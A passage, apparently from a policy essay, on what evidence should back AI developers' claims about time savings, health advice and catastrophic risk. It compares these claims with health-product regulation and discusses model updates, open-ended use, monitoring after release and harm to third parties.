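|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A measurable saving | Better decisions by users | Absence of a very rare harm |
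| Type of product | Users can judge the writing, but not easily the time saved | Users often cannot tell whether advice was right | The public cannot judge the risk at all |
| Benefit if true | Some time saved | Earlier treatment and fewer wasted visits | People can use a valuable model without fear |
| Ease of proof | A trial lasting a few days | A trial with written cases is fairly quick; one with patients is slow | No direct trial is possible |
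| Harm if false | A wasted subscription | Delayed treatment, possibly death | Many deaths |
| What experts would expect | Timed work with and without the tool | A randomised trial with ordinary users, then monitoring | Several kinds of test and outside review, with no agreed amount |

The company needs to run a modest experiment on the writing aid. It could randomly assign 200 emails to be written with or without the tool and time the work, including corrections. The experiment is so cheap that the company has little excuse for relying on a survey. A survey would be enough if the company claimed only that customers enjoy the tool.

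For the health assistant, nearly every factor favours a randomised trial. The trial should include ordinary people, because the claim is about users' knowledge rather than the model's. Neither a high score on a medical exam nor a large number of grateful letters would be a reasonable basis for the claim.

The factors conflict most for the claim about catastrophe. The harm would be enormous, which calls for very strong proof, but that proof is extremely hard to get, which is normally a reason to accept less. A regulator can sensibly accept indirect evidence for a food that might prevent disease over 20 years. If it did the same for catastrophe, developers could make the most reassuring claims about the dangers they understand least.

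A better answer is for developers to make a narrower claim. No developer currently has a reasonable basis for saying that a powerful model poses no catastrophic risk, but a developer may have a reasonable basis for saying that specified tests found no sign that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that named outsiders agreed. This claim is less comforting, but honest developers would have to change little to adopt it, since most already describe such risks as "low" or "very low" rather than zero.

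### Where the comparison with health breaks down

Health advertising is a useful model for AI claims because its regulators have dealt with testimonials, dropouts and placebo effects for a century. But AI differs from medicine in ways that affect what can be concluded from evidence.

A developer may replace its model several times before a trial is over, whereas a drug on sale is the same one that was tested. Lee and colleagues add that a company whose product runs on another company's model may not control the updates. A hospital could test an assistant in March and have a different one in April without buying anything new. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose stating the conditions under which each finding expires.

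Developers could not repeat a full trial for every update, but they could state which version they tested for each claim and run a shorter test on the next version. A company that found its health assistant helpful in a large trial might repeat the hardest 50 cases with new users after each update. That would catch a large decline but could easily miss a small one, so the company would still need to repeat the larger trial from time to time.

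AI models also have far more uses than drugs. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and even the panels that reviewed old drugs in the 1960s considered only about four claims per drug. Someone may ask the same chatbot about a rash, a tax return and a divorce, and a trial of its advice on rashes would be very weak evidence about its advice on divorce. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, and that the same question can produce different answers.

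Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because doctors prescribe drugs for uses that nobody tested, and some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a product. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after a drug or vaccine goes on sale. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosing for boys and young men. AI developers need this kind of evidence even more than drug makers do, because they can predict fewer of the ways people will use their products.

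The last difference is who gets hurt. A drug's side effects mostly harm the patient, who could have read the warnings, though there are exceptions. Overusing antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. With AI, the worst risks centrally involve harm to people other than the user. A criminal who uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers could harm patients who may never have used the model or seen an advertisement for it.

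Advertising law is a poor fit for AI safety claims because its test is whether a claim misled its intended audience about something that affects their choices. A software company choosing a coding model might care a great deal about its speed and very little about whether it helps someone else build a weapon. The company could be fully informed and satisfied with its purchase without other people being any safer.
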